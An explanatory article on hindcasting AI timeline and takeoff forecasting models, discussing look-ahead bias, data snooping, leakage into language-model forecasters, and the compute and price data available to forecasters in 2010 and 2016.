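# Hindcasting AI Timeline and Takeoff Models

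## What it means to run an AI forecasting model from a past date

Several researchers have built quantitative models that forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most human work, or how quickly that change will happen once it begins. These models take measurable quantities, such as the price of computing or AI systems' scores on standard tests, and project them forward to a date or range of dates. Most of those dates are still in the future, so the models are hard to check. A hindcast partly solves this problem. An analyst picks a past date, called the vantage date, runs the model using only what was available then, and compares the output with what followed. The information set is the data, estimates and theories that a forecaster could have used on the vantage date.

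Economists also hindcast technology prices. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, "pretend to be at a given date in the past" and forecast costs that are already known, which they note some people call backtesting. They do this mainly to test the model's predictions, because an analyst can tune almost any model to match a record, whether or not it can predict anything.

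*Hindcast* (2026) uses "hindcast" in a related sense, for a test of AI systems as forecasters. The system answers questions that prediction markets have already settled, with access only to an archive that ends before the answer was known. *FinForesight* (2026), which covers financial questions, calls much the same thing "pastcasting". In these tests the AI makes the forecast, whereas in what follows people forecast AI progress. Both kinds of test are vulnerable to look-ahead bias, the error that arises when something learned after the vantage date influences the forecast.

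### The quantities involved

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes training as trial and error on a massive scale, in which the system guesses, receives the right answer, adjusts, and repeats this millions of times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

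Hardware price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard also from Epoch AI, it has risen 49% a year for AI chips since 2023. At that rate, a budget that bought 100 units of computing in 2023 would buy about 330 three years later.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the FLOP later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the figure had dropped 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Other tasks and methods give other rates. For language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimates that the compute requirement halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues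 (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a sixfold fall per year, but their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. Hernandez and Brown estimate that it grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, because the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient. They call the estimate speculative, and Epoch AI later judged the compute trend behind the 300,000 figure too steep.

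Many of the models estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, quantified this as world output growing 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 25% a year, the world economy would double in a little over three years, compared with more than twenty at 3%. Some authors use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a similar threshold.

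### Three kinds of model

One kind of model forecasts the year in which enough compute to train transformative AI becomes affordable. The standard example is Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as the biological anchors model, to which Epoch AI has published a guide. It estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Cotra based these estimates on biology, and their medians range from about 10^28 FLOP, roughly what one human brain computes by age 32, to about 10^41 FLOP, for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The report also estimates how much compute a developer could afford each year, which depends on spending, price-performance and algorithmic progress. The forecast date is the year when affordable compute reaches the requirement. Because the requirement is a probability distribution, the model gives a probability for each year, and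 Cotra's median was about 2050.

Another kind of model extends a benchmark trend. A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years as scores approach 100%, so Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them. Their model gives each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability minus difficulty grows, passing 50% where the two are equal. When the model is fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 systems, the capability of the best available system rises by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that line for three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, against 2.65 for GPT-5. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Ho and colleagues convert the 2028 capability into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval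 of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive. It doesn't rely on a theory of why capabilities grow, so it can't identify the capability at which AI becomes transformative.

The remaining kind of model simulates takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate 100%. His best guess is that the second needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the first, though he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. The simulation estimates how long developers take to cross that gap. Spending buys compute, a larger training run yields an AI that can do more tasks, that AI takes over part of the research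 on chips and algorithms, and the research speeds up the next round. A rough calculation with human investment alone gives about 8 years. The full simulation, which includes the feedback from AI to research, gives 5 years, and the median over many random draws of the inputs is 3.

### The steps, on an invented price

Suppose the yearly price record for a memory device runs from 2005 to 2010: $100, $82, $62, $52, $40 and $33. In 2015 the device costs $14. The device and its prices are made up, but the forecasting rule comes from Farmer and Lafond.

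1. Choose the vantage date: 2010.
2. List the information set. It holds the six prices from 2005 to 2010. It excludes the 2015 price, and also anything the analyst has picked up from seeing that price, such as the knowledge that the decline slowed.
3. Fix the model before running it. Here the rule is that the price keeps changing at its average rate over the last five years. If y is the logarithm of the latest price and μ the average yearly change in that logarithm, the forecast for τ years ahead is y + μτ.
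4. Run it. The average change is −0.222 a year, a fall of about 20%, and the forecast for 2015 is $10.89. Farmer and Lafond also supply an error range, which widens in proportion to √(τ + τ²/5): the first term covers random shocks that pile up, the second covers the chance that five years of data gave the wrong rate. With these prices the 95% range is roughly $7.30 to $16.30.
5. Compare. The true price, $14, is 29% above the central forecast and inside the range.

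The same steps apply to an AI model, but each takes more work. The information set for 2016 includes AlexNet and several of its successors, but not the 44-fold figure, which Hernandez and Brown published in 2020. Fixing the model is also awkward, because Cotra designed hers in 2020 and running it from 2010 means using a later idea.

The analyst must also decide how to handle inputs that a forecaster would have had to guess. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) relates the cost of a technology to how much of it the world has produced. It follows Farmer and Lafond's procedure but treats later production as known. This makes it a conditional hindcast, which tests the model's structure using the true inputs.

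### Exercises that resemble a hindcast

The practice closest to hindcasting is grading a forecast that somebody published at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog review, compares the growth rates assumed by Cotra and Davidson with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the later data show 10.7-fold growth. Effective compute would take eighteen years to grow by ten orders of magnitude at the slower rate, and a little under ten years at the faster rate. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be 30% a year and which the newer estimate puts at 200%.

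The review grades Cotra's 2020 forecast, which includes her own judgement. It is not a hindcast, because nobody reconstructed the information available in 2020 and ran a model on it. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and deliberately lengthened it because she thought a transformative task would be harder to optimise than a narrow test. A hindcast from 2020 that used the published rate unaltered would have assumed that algorithms improved about 68% a year, which is still too slow, but by less than her rate. Grading a recorded forecast ensures that later knowledge did not influence it, but is possible only where somebody wrote one down.

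Fitting a curve to the whole record is a weaker test than running a model from a past date, though it can look more impressive. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A line fitted to that growth passes close to the models of 2023 and 2025 because they helped set its slope, so the close fit doesn't show that a forecaster in 2020 would have foreseen them. In the invented case, a curve drawn through the 2005 and 2015 prices falls about 18% a year and must give exactly $14 for 2015, because that price was used to draw it.

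Ho and colleagues used the same data to describe a past trend and to test a forecast from a past date. A bent line fitted to their full series rose 0.35 units a year up to April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. When they extended a straight line from the start of September 2024, it slightly underestimated the systems released over the next year. For this second exercise, a small published hindcast, they deliberately chose the hardest date available, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

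Updating a model with new data is the third thing people may confuse with a hindcast. Davidson's 2023 framework put the median arrival of AGI at 2043. In 2025, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, John Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's and got 2030. This is a new forecast made with 2025 information, so it doesn't test the original model, even if the answer looks better. Astral Codex Ten welcomes the fit between 2030 and what people currently expect, but that only shows agreement with other forecasts, and all of them could be wrong together. Likewise, rerunning the device model in 2015 on the latest five years of data gives a forecast of about $5.90 for 2020 but doesn't show how well the rule worked in 2010.

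### What to compare the output with

The device had a price in 2015 that anyone could look up. There is no such fact for transformative AI, because people have not agreed that it has happened; the same 2026 review still describes AGI as not yet invented. A model that put the date in 2045 therefore cannot yet be shown right or wrong. Earlier forecasts can be compared, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose two models run from 2016 gave a 10% and a 1% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2025. Since it did not arrive, the record favours the second model by 0.99 to 0.90, which should raise anyone's odds on that model by about a tenth.

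For the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), forecasters rated open questions on importance and feasibility. Most said it was highly important to know how effective long-term forecasts are, but that question ranked last on feasibility. Long-term forecasts take a long time to resolve, and most of the older ones were too vague to score.

A hindcast can be scored on an intermediate target, a quantity that the model has to compute on the way to its final answer and that can already be checked against the record. For affordability models, the natural target is frontier training compute, the compute used in the largest training runs at the time, since half of the model is an estimate of it for each year. The analyst has to specify the data series beforehand because growth rates differ between series. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives growth of 4.4-fold a year for notable models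 since 2010 and fivefold for frontier language models since 2020, a difference that compounds to more than a factor of three over a decade. The target can also be a dated milestone, such as the year in which a training run first passes 10^26 FLOP or a system first manages hour-long tasks.

Takeoff models are harder to supply with past data. Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He concedes that the share AI could automate would be difficult to measure in practice, and in 2023 he estimated it at below 1%. An analyst who hindcasts such a model has to rely instead on the inputs that drive it, such as spending on the largest training run or the rate at which algorithms improve.

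An intermediate target tests only the part of the model that produces it. For example, the biological anchors model, run from 2016, could predict 2025's frontier compute exactly without narrowing the gap of thirteen powers of ten between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors.

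## How later knowledge gets into a hindcast

In the memory-device example, a modeler can easily delete the 2015 price but will find it harder to forget that the decline had slowed. Much of the trouble with AI hindcasts comes from knowledge that is similarly hard to forget. Look-ahead bias can enter through the data, the parameters, the form of the model, the target, and the choice of one trend from many. Checking publication dates works fairly well for the data and parameters but does little about the other three.

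### Data and parameters

Suppose an analyst in 2026 wants to forecast training compute from the standpoint of 2018. The convenient source is Epoch AI's series, which shows compute for notable models growing 4.4-fold a year, but a forecaster in 2018 didn't have it. OpenAI had just published an estimate of 300,000-fold growth, which works out to eightfold a year or more. Extended from 2018 to 2025, the two rates give results more than seventyfold apart. An analyst who uses the modern series therefore gives the 2018 forecaster a much more accurate growth rate than the one published at the time.

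A hindcast can avoid later revisions by using vintage data, the series as it stood on the vantage date, but the old version may no longer be available. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example from finance in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many data repositories no longer give the original figures.

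Later knowledge also gets in through parameters. A run of the biological anchors model from 2016 needs a rate of algorithmic progress, and the obvious choice is Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which dates from 2020. Over the nine years to 2025, that rate multiplies effective compute by about 107. A 2016 forecaster who assumed no algorithmic progress would have missed all of that, and one who assumed a halving every two to three years, roughly as Cotra later did, would have got a factor of 8 to 23. The analyst could remove the later data by redoing the measurement with only the networks published by 2016, but the decision to measure progress by the FLOP needed to match AlexNet would still come from 2020.

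### The form of the model

Cotra's choice of training compute as the key variable seems natural now because deep learning kept improving as developers spent more compute on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that it was not natural earlier. The essay is a series of imagined arguments with past forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988. At that time, chess programs searched a tree of possible moves and needed little or no training, and researchers could not train neural networks more than about three layers deep. Moravec therefore compared the brain's running speed, which he put at 10^13 operations a second, with the speed of supercomputers, and did not consider training compute.

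In 2007, according to Yudkowsky, there was still no standard way to spend far more compute on one model and get a better result. That year's winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. An analyst who runs Cotra's model with a 2010 start date therefore gives the 2010 forecaster the most useful fact about the next decade, that a standard way to improve a single model with far more compute would appear. A 2016 start date leaks less later knowledge, because AlexNet and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, were already public.

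The model also assumes that better algorithms and more compute can substitute for each other at a steady rate, which Yudkowsky tests with the history of Go. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds this implausible because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to get deeper networks to train. Cotra replied in a comment under the essay that her definition allows a well-funded team a few years to work out how to use the older methods at scale. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more compute, but was unsure how much more.

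Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reported in the same comments that a modern chess engine could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the actual winner. He also found that the old algorithms basically could not reach 2015 performance with more compute. This suggests that the exchange rate between algorithms and compute depends on whether the analyst looks backwards or forwards, and a forecaster at the vantage date could only look forwards.

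### The target

An analyst also has to decide what to forecast. Language looks like the right choice today, but a forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have picked board games, since AlphaGo had just beaten a leading professional. Asking that forecaster when AI will write good essays already reveals where progress will come.

Paleka and colleagues found a similar fault in tests of AI forecasters, for which researchers often write the questions after the events. They judged over 90% of the questions in one dataset, built from news reports, too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They call the 90% figure a subjective estimate, but they also found that weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the dataset's yes/no questions correctly, so many answers must be guessable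 from the questions alone. Lists of AI milestones can have the same problem. A list written in 2026 is likely to contain many things AI has achieved and few of the things people expected in 2010 and have since forgotten.

The date of scoring can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question will be scored in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and at least 10% in another could be answered by similar reasoning, without forecasting. Conversely, if an analyst can already score the question "transformative AI by 2040?" in 2026, the answer must be yes.

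### Choosing one trend from many

Data snooping means trying many trends or models on the same history and reporting the one that fits. Suppose an analyst extends 20 trends that were visible in 2010 and checks which ones seem to have predicted some later outcome. If each has a 10% chance of seeming right by luck, two will on average. If the trends are also independent, the chance that at least one seems right is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Publishing only a successful trend therefore provides almost no evidence that it was a good predictor.

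AI trends are not independent. Chip prices, supercomputer speeds and training compute all depend partly on how fast chipmakers improve their products. If all 20 trends always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a lucky hit would be only 10%. With five independent groups of four, where the members of a group always agree, it would be 41%. But dependence can raise the chance. If there are only ten possible outcomes, all equally likely, and ten trends each predict a different one, one trend is certain to be right. Forecasts of an arrival date are a little like this, because trends that point to 2015, 2020, 2025 and so on together cover the range of possible dates.

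The 20 trends can be versions of a few data series. Five series, each with two possible start years and with or without the outliers, make 20 versions. These resemble one another, so the chance of a lucky hit is below 88%, but it is well above 10% unless the versions are nearly identical.

Yudkowsky takes this much further in his objection to hindcasts of AI. He writes that an analyst with hindsight can "look over a thousand possible trends and invent rules of prediction" that nobody highlighted at the time. He was following the field and doesn't recall anyone predicting the shape of AI in 2020. He expects somebody in 2040 to say that everything since 2020 happened on trend, but thinks nobody can tell now which trend that person will choose. He also suspects that the rules stay loose enough to be adjusted to fit the outcome. For example, if a theory holds that a coin always comes up heads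 on certain occasions, its author can decide which occasions count after seeing how the coin landed.

His argument has two premises. The first is that a later observer can always find a trend that fits. Whether this is true depends on how many trends there are and how strict the test is. If each trend independently has a 1% chance of fitting, at least one fit is practically certain among a thousand trends, but the chance is only 18% among 20. An analyst can therefore avoid most of the problem by requiring a close match from a short list of trends.

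The other premise is that nobody could have named the trend beforehand, but Yudkowsky's essay contains a counterexample. Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, and a footnote in the essay says that this happened in 2008, so his forecast of the growth in computing power was off by about two years over two decades. Christiano, who said he had only skimmed the essay, similarly wrote in the comments that he thinks forecasts of this kind have done well compared with the alternatives, and asked what method the critics would have used instead.

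Moravec's correct hardware forecast doesn't fully answer the objection, because he had to guess how much hardware would be enough, and others guessed differently. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2×10^16 operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. People could identify the compute trend in advance, but they had no agreed way to turn it into a date for AI. An analyst who now cites Moravec because his hardware forecast came true is choosing among forecasters by their results, which is data snooping again.

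### What tests of language models show about leakage

Researchers can measure leakage in language models directly, because they can control a model's training data, or at least date it. They usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

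Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, deliberately leaked outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model further, each on 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents gave the outcomes. The other copy's documents were the same but with the outcomes removed, so both copies gained the same recent background. Each question had between 0 and 64 documents. The copies scored about the same on questions with no documents. A single document improved the Brier score of the copy trained on the outcomes by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The improvement was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth.

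They also give a formula for how much leakage improves a forecast's score. Let H be the honest forecast, Y the outcome, and w the extent, from 0 to 1, to which leaked information pulls the forecast towards the outcome. The forecast becomes (1 − w)H + wY. Its error is multiplied by 1 − w, so its squared error falls by the share w(2 − w). If the honest forecast of an event that happened was 20%, the Brier score is 0.64. When w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 60% and the score falls to 0.16, which is 75% of the improvement a full leak would give. When w is 0.3, the improvement is 51% of the maximum. In the planted-leak experiment, the formula fitted most groups of questions but overstated the improvement on the hardest.

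The algebra holds for any squared error, so it applies to human analysts too. Suppose an honest 2016 forecast of frontier compute in 2025 would have been wrong by two orders of magnitude. If the analyst's vague sense of what happened moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the squared error drops by three quarters, even if the analyst never looked up any later numbers.

Leakage is much harder to detect after the event. The standard check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie applied this kind of comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still looked contaminated. Training data legitimately contain more information relevant to events soon after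 the cutoff than to later ones, and the check cannot separate that advantage from leakage. Using outside reference points, such as forecasts archived before the events, they found a clear sign of leakage in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five other models showed no statistically significant sign, but the tests could have missed leaks that improved the Brier score by less than roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

### What the remedies close

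The table lists four ways to keep later knowledge out and the routes that each one closes.

| Remedy | Later data | Later parameters | Form of the model | Target | One trend from many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated sources only | Yes, if the originals survive | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model fixed before anyone consults the outcomes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Analysts who work separately | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
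| Publication of every trend tried | No | No | No | Partly | Yes, if the list is complete |

Later knowledge can enter a hindcast even when a search is limited to old sources. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only in the pandemic. The search engine had ranked old pages by their later importance. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much later information leaked into three language models' forecasts on 2,769 questions. They split each model's stated reasoning into separate claims, estimated how much each claim moved the forecast, and checked when the information became public. When the prompt only stated a cutoff date, later information made up 1.0% to 5.2% of the reasoning that drove the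 forecasts on older questions. Adding a date-filtered web search raised these shares by 2.5 to 4.7 times. With the search, later information also made up 17% to 19% of that reasoning on newer questions, where the training data could not contain the answers.

Checking each claim's date separately cut the leaked share on the older questions by 83% to 89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. An analyst who collects papers for a 2016 information set should check each one the same way, including any figures that authors or websites revised later. A copy of the record that nobody can change is better still. *Hindcast* uses monthly snapshots of the discussion site Reddit and compares every post's timestamp with the vantage date before releasing the post.

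But the same benchmark also shows that later knowledge can get in even when every document is old. Its builders kept a prediction market only if the archive strongly supported the side that went on to win, which left 216 markets. A real forecaster could not have filtered questions by their outcomes, so the gains that *Hindcast* reports from searching the archive probably overstate what searching would have been worth at the time. An AI hindcast would have the same problem if its reading list for 2016 contained only genuine 2016 papers that later turned out to be right.

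Fixing the model before consulting the outcomes stops an analyst from adjusting it until it fits. For one of their tests, Zhang and Stadie wrote down in advance how they would pick the comparison model, and elsewhere they recorded where they had departed from their plan. A written plan that names one trend and one target leaves little room for snooping. But even without consulting the numbers, anyone planning a hindcast in 2026 already has a good idea of how AI turned out.

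Analysts can divide the work so that one gathers the information set, another builds the model from it, and a third does the scoring. The person who gathers the sources then can't favour those that suit the model. Alternatively, several people can each build a complete hindcast, and the spread of their answers shows how much the result depends on personal choices. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all share the same hindsight.

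If analysts publish every trend they tried, readers can correct for luck. If there were 20 trends, and readers accept a hit only when luck alone would produce one that good less than 0.5% of the time, the chance of accepting at least one false hit stays below 10%, whether or not the trends are independent. The correction will be incomplete, though, because the list will leave out trends that the analyst dismissed at a glance and those that other people tried and never wrote up.

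None of the four precautions keeps later knowledge out of the form of the model. They govern which documents and numbers an analyst uses and when, but the form depends on what the analyst thinks drives AI progress, and everyone now available to do the work has seen deep learning succeed. Sources from 2010 contain forecasts based on compute and forecasts based on other things, and an analyst today chooses the compute-based ones knowing what happened later. Fixing the model early, or having five people fix it separately, doesn't help if they all start from training compute. A complete list of the trends they tried would contain only variables that seem worth trying now. To prevent this, someone who didn't know the outcome would have to choose the variable.

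### Could a language model stand in for the past forecaster?

The simplest way to imitate a forecaster from the past is to tell a current language model to ignore everything after the vantage date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff and about 275 after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If this had worked, the models would have scored the same on both groups, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% in business questions but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, where the press had covered the outcomes heavily.

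Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Models built for such reasoning had larger gaps in Brier score than the others (0.086 against 0.064), although nearly 99% of their written reasoning didn't refer to later events. A forecast can draw on later information that the reasoning never mentions, which also weakens the result from Zhang, Chen and Stadie, who measured leakage in the stated reasoning.

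The 52% is probably too high an estimate of leakage alone, since the later questions may have been harder. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out with questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 on them, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. But DeepSeek's data also included more recent background on late 2024, which is the legitimate advantage that Zhang and Stadie warn about. Even so, researchers cannot rely on the instruction to make a model forecast as if it were 2016.

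A more promising stand-in is a model that never saw later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so there is one for 2016 but none for 2010. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens. In a test on predicting stock returns from news headlines, models whose training data covered the outcome period gained an extra 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per standard deviation, which measures look-ahead bias in financial terms. Other researchers have built families with cutoffs going back to 2000, which would cover a 2010 vantage date. *NoLBERT* (2025) was trained only on text written between 1976 and 1995. Its training data also excludes older text because words change meaning. For example, "running a program" once meant organising an event.

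Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text takes a lot of work. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, and had to remove library ownership stamps, web addresses and notes by modern editors. They point to leakage in an earlier model, which had a 1930 cutoff but correctly named the US president in 1936. Later knowledge can also leak in when developers teach a model to answer questions, because the example answers usually come from modern people or modern AI. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose vocabulary came from the old documents, apart from a short list of common function words. However, they used a modern model, Claude Opus, to write the questions for their first thousand examples, and had people check these for leaked knowledge.

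Date-limited models are weak forecasters. The 1913 model answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77%, although some of the difference must come from subject matter unfamiliar before 1913. The *DatedGPT* models have 1.3 billion weights, tiny by current standards. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on what someone could have predicted. Such a bound is informative only when the model succeeds. If a 2016 model never mentions training compute, an expert in 2016 might still have mentioned it.

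However, a date-limited model could help with the form of the forecasting model, where the other remedies fail. An analyst would ask the 2016 version an open question, such as which measurements best predict progress in AI, and record every answer, since reporting only the best would be data snooping. If it often named training compute, that would be evidence that the idea was already common in what people wrote by 2016. The question should not mention compute, because that would supply the hint that the exercise is meant to exclude. The published tests of these models cover stock returns, historical events and general language ability, which are much easier to score than a forecaster's choice of variable.

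## What data a forecaster had in 2010 and in 2016

A hindcast from 2010 or 2016 may need up to six inputs: the price of computing, the compute used in the largest training runs, spending on those runs, the pace of algorithmic progress, the computation a human brain performs, and AI systems' test scores.

In a given year, the data on an input might be scattered across research papers, compiled into a series, or already used in that form to predict AI. Forecasters were using computing prices by 1988, when Moravec extended the price trend to 2010, but the data on training compute were still scattered across papers in 2016.

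### Computing prices and the brain

In both 2010 and 2016, a forecaster's best records were on the price of computing. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that computer power had grown 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold about every five years. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, covered 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to microprocessors. He measured how many standard calculations each did per second, relative to a person working by hand, and put the data in a public spreadsheet.

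A forecaster in 2010 could also use the roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software) that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), Sandberg and Bostrom found that the instructions per second a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 5.6 years over the long run and every 3.5 years most recently. The FLOP per second a dollar could buy grew more slowly, tenfold every 7.7 years. At these three rates, computing would become about 60, 700 and 20 times cheaper, respectively, over the ten years to 2020.

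Training a neural network consists mostly of FLOP, so 7.7 years was the relevant figure, and it held up well. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers the graphics chips (GPUs) that developers use for training, and it finds that price performance improved tenfold every 7.6 years in a sample of 91 GPUs and every 9.8 years among the leading ones.

By 2016 it was harder to choose a growth rate for computing per dollar. AI Impacts reported that computing per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous quarter century, but only every 10 to 16 years over the latest six to eight. Over a decade, the four-year rate gives a gain of about 300-fold and the slower rates give 4-fold to 10-fold. The article is dated 10 March 2015, but somebody must have revised it, because it cites data up to 2017, as does its companion, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*.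 An analyst who treats it as a 2015 source is using later knowledge, unless an archived copy has the same figures. Later researchers also disagree about when the slowdown began. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, allowed for new chip types and cloud computing and found that the fall in costs slowed from the mid-2010s but not earlier.

These compilations are only partly independent, because much of Nordhaus's data and much of a series that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended to 2014 come from Moravec's *Mind Children*. Both show a tenfold gain about every five years since 1940, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

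In both 2010 and 2016, a forecaster had Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power, which both men had used in forecasts. One estimate is 2,000 times the other. Computing per dollar would take 13 years to grow that much if it grew tenfold every four years, or 25 years at Sandberg and Bostrom's rate of tenfold every 7.7 years. Researchers still don't agree on a value.

### Research papers held the compute figures

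Nobody had published a data series on training compute by 2016. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work, and the earliest series it lists is OpenAI's *AI and Compute* from May 2018, under the name *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. OpenAI's researchers worked mostly from details reported in the original papers.

The AlexNet paper, for example, stated that the network took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card could do at most 1.58 trillion FLOP a second, and the researchers assumed that training used a third of that:

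2 cards × 1.58×10^12 FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5×10^17 FLOP

They checked the answer by counting operations. The network trained on 1.2 million images 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. Each multiply-add is two operations, and training on an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it. The product is again about 5×10^17 operations. Anyone could have done either calculation in 2012.

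The table gives the same information for four later systems. Where OpenAI used both methods, it shows both results.

| System | Paper | Hardware | Chip-days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 2012 | 2 GPUs, 5 to 6 days | 11 | 5×10^17 |
| VGG (images) | September 2014 | 4 GPUs, 15 days | 60 | 0.9 to 1.0×10^19 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | December 2015 | 16 GPUs, 5 days | 80 | 2.1 to 2.6×10^19 |
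| Xception (images) | October 2016 | 60 GPUs, 30 days | 1,800 | 4.5×10^20 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | November 2016 | 800 GPUs, 28 days | 22,400 | 1.9 to 2.8×10^21 |

A rough calculation illustrates how much the month of the vantage date matters. Compute grew about 50-fold in the 39 months between AlexNet and Deep Speech 2, doubling about every seven months. A forecaster in January 2016 could have worked that out from the two papers. By December 2016 the last row was also available, and compute grew about 4,000-fold in the 50 months from AlexNet to that row, doubling roughly every four months.

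Both results depend on which papers the forecaster picks, and OpenAI picked these in 2018, knowing which ones had used a lot of compute. DQN, a 2013 system from DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games, was among the most discussed of its time. By OpenAI's count, its training used 2.3×10^15 FLOP, about 1/200 of what AlexNet used. A forecaster who chose DQN as the later point would have concluded that training compute was falling.

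### The break in training compute

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that training compute began growing faster around 2010. Before then, it doubled every 21.3 months (95% interval 17 to 29), based on 19 systems. Afterwards, it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0), based on 72 systems, excluding exceptionally large ones.

Over ten years, training compute doubles six times at the old rate and twenty times at the new one, giving growth of 64-fold and about a million-fold respectively. The ends of the intervals give 17-fold to 133-fold growth at the old rate and 10,000-fold to 250-million-fold at the new one, so "a million-fold" is a central figure within a very wide range. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which extends the record to May 2024 with three times as many compute estimates, supports that figure. It gives growth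 of 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), or 1.3 million-fold over ten years.

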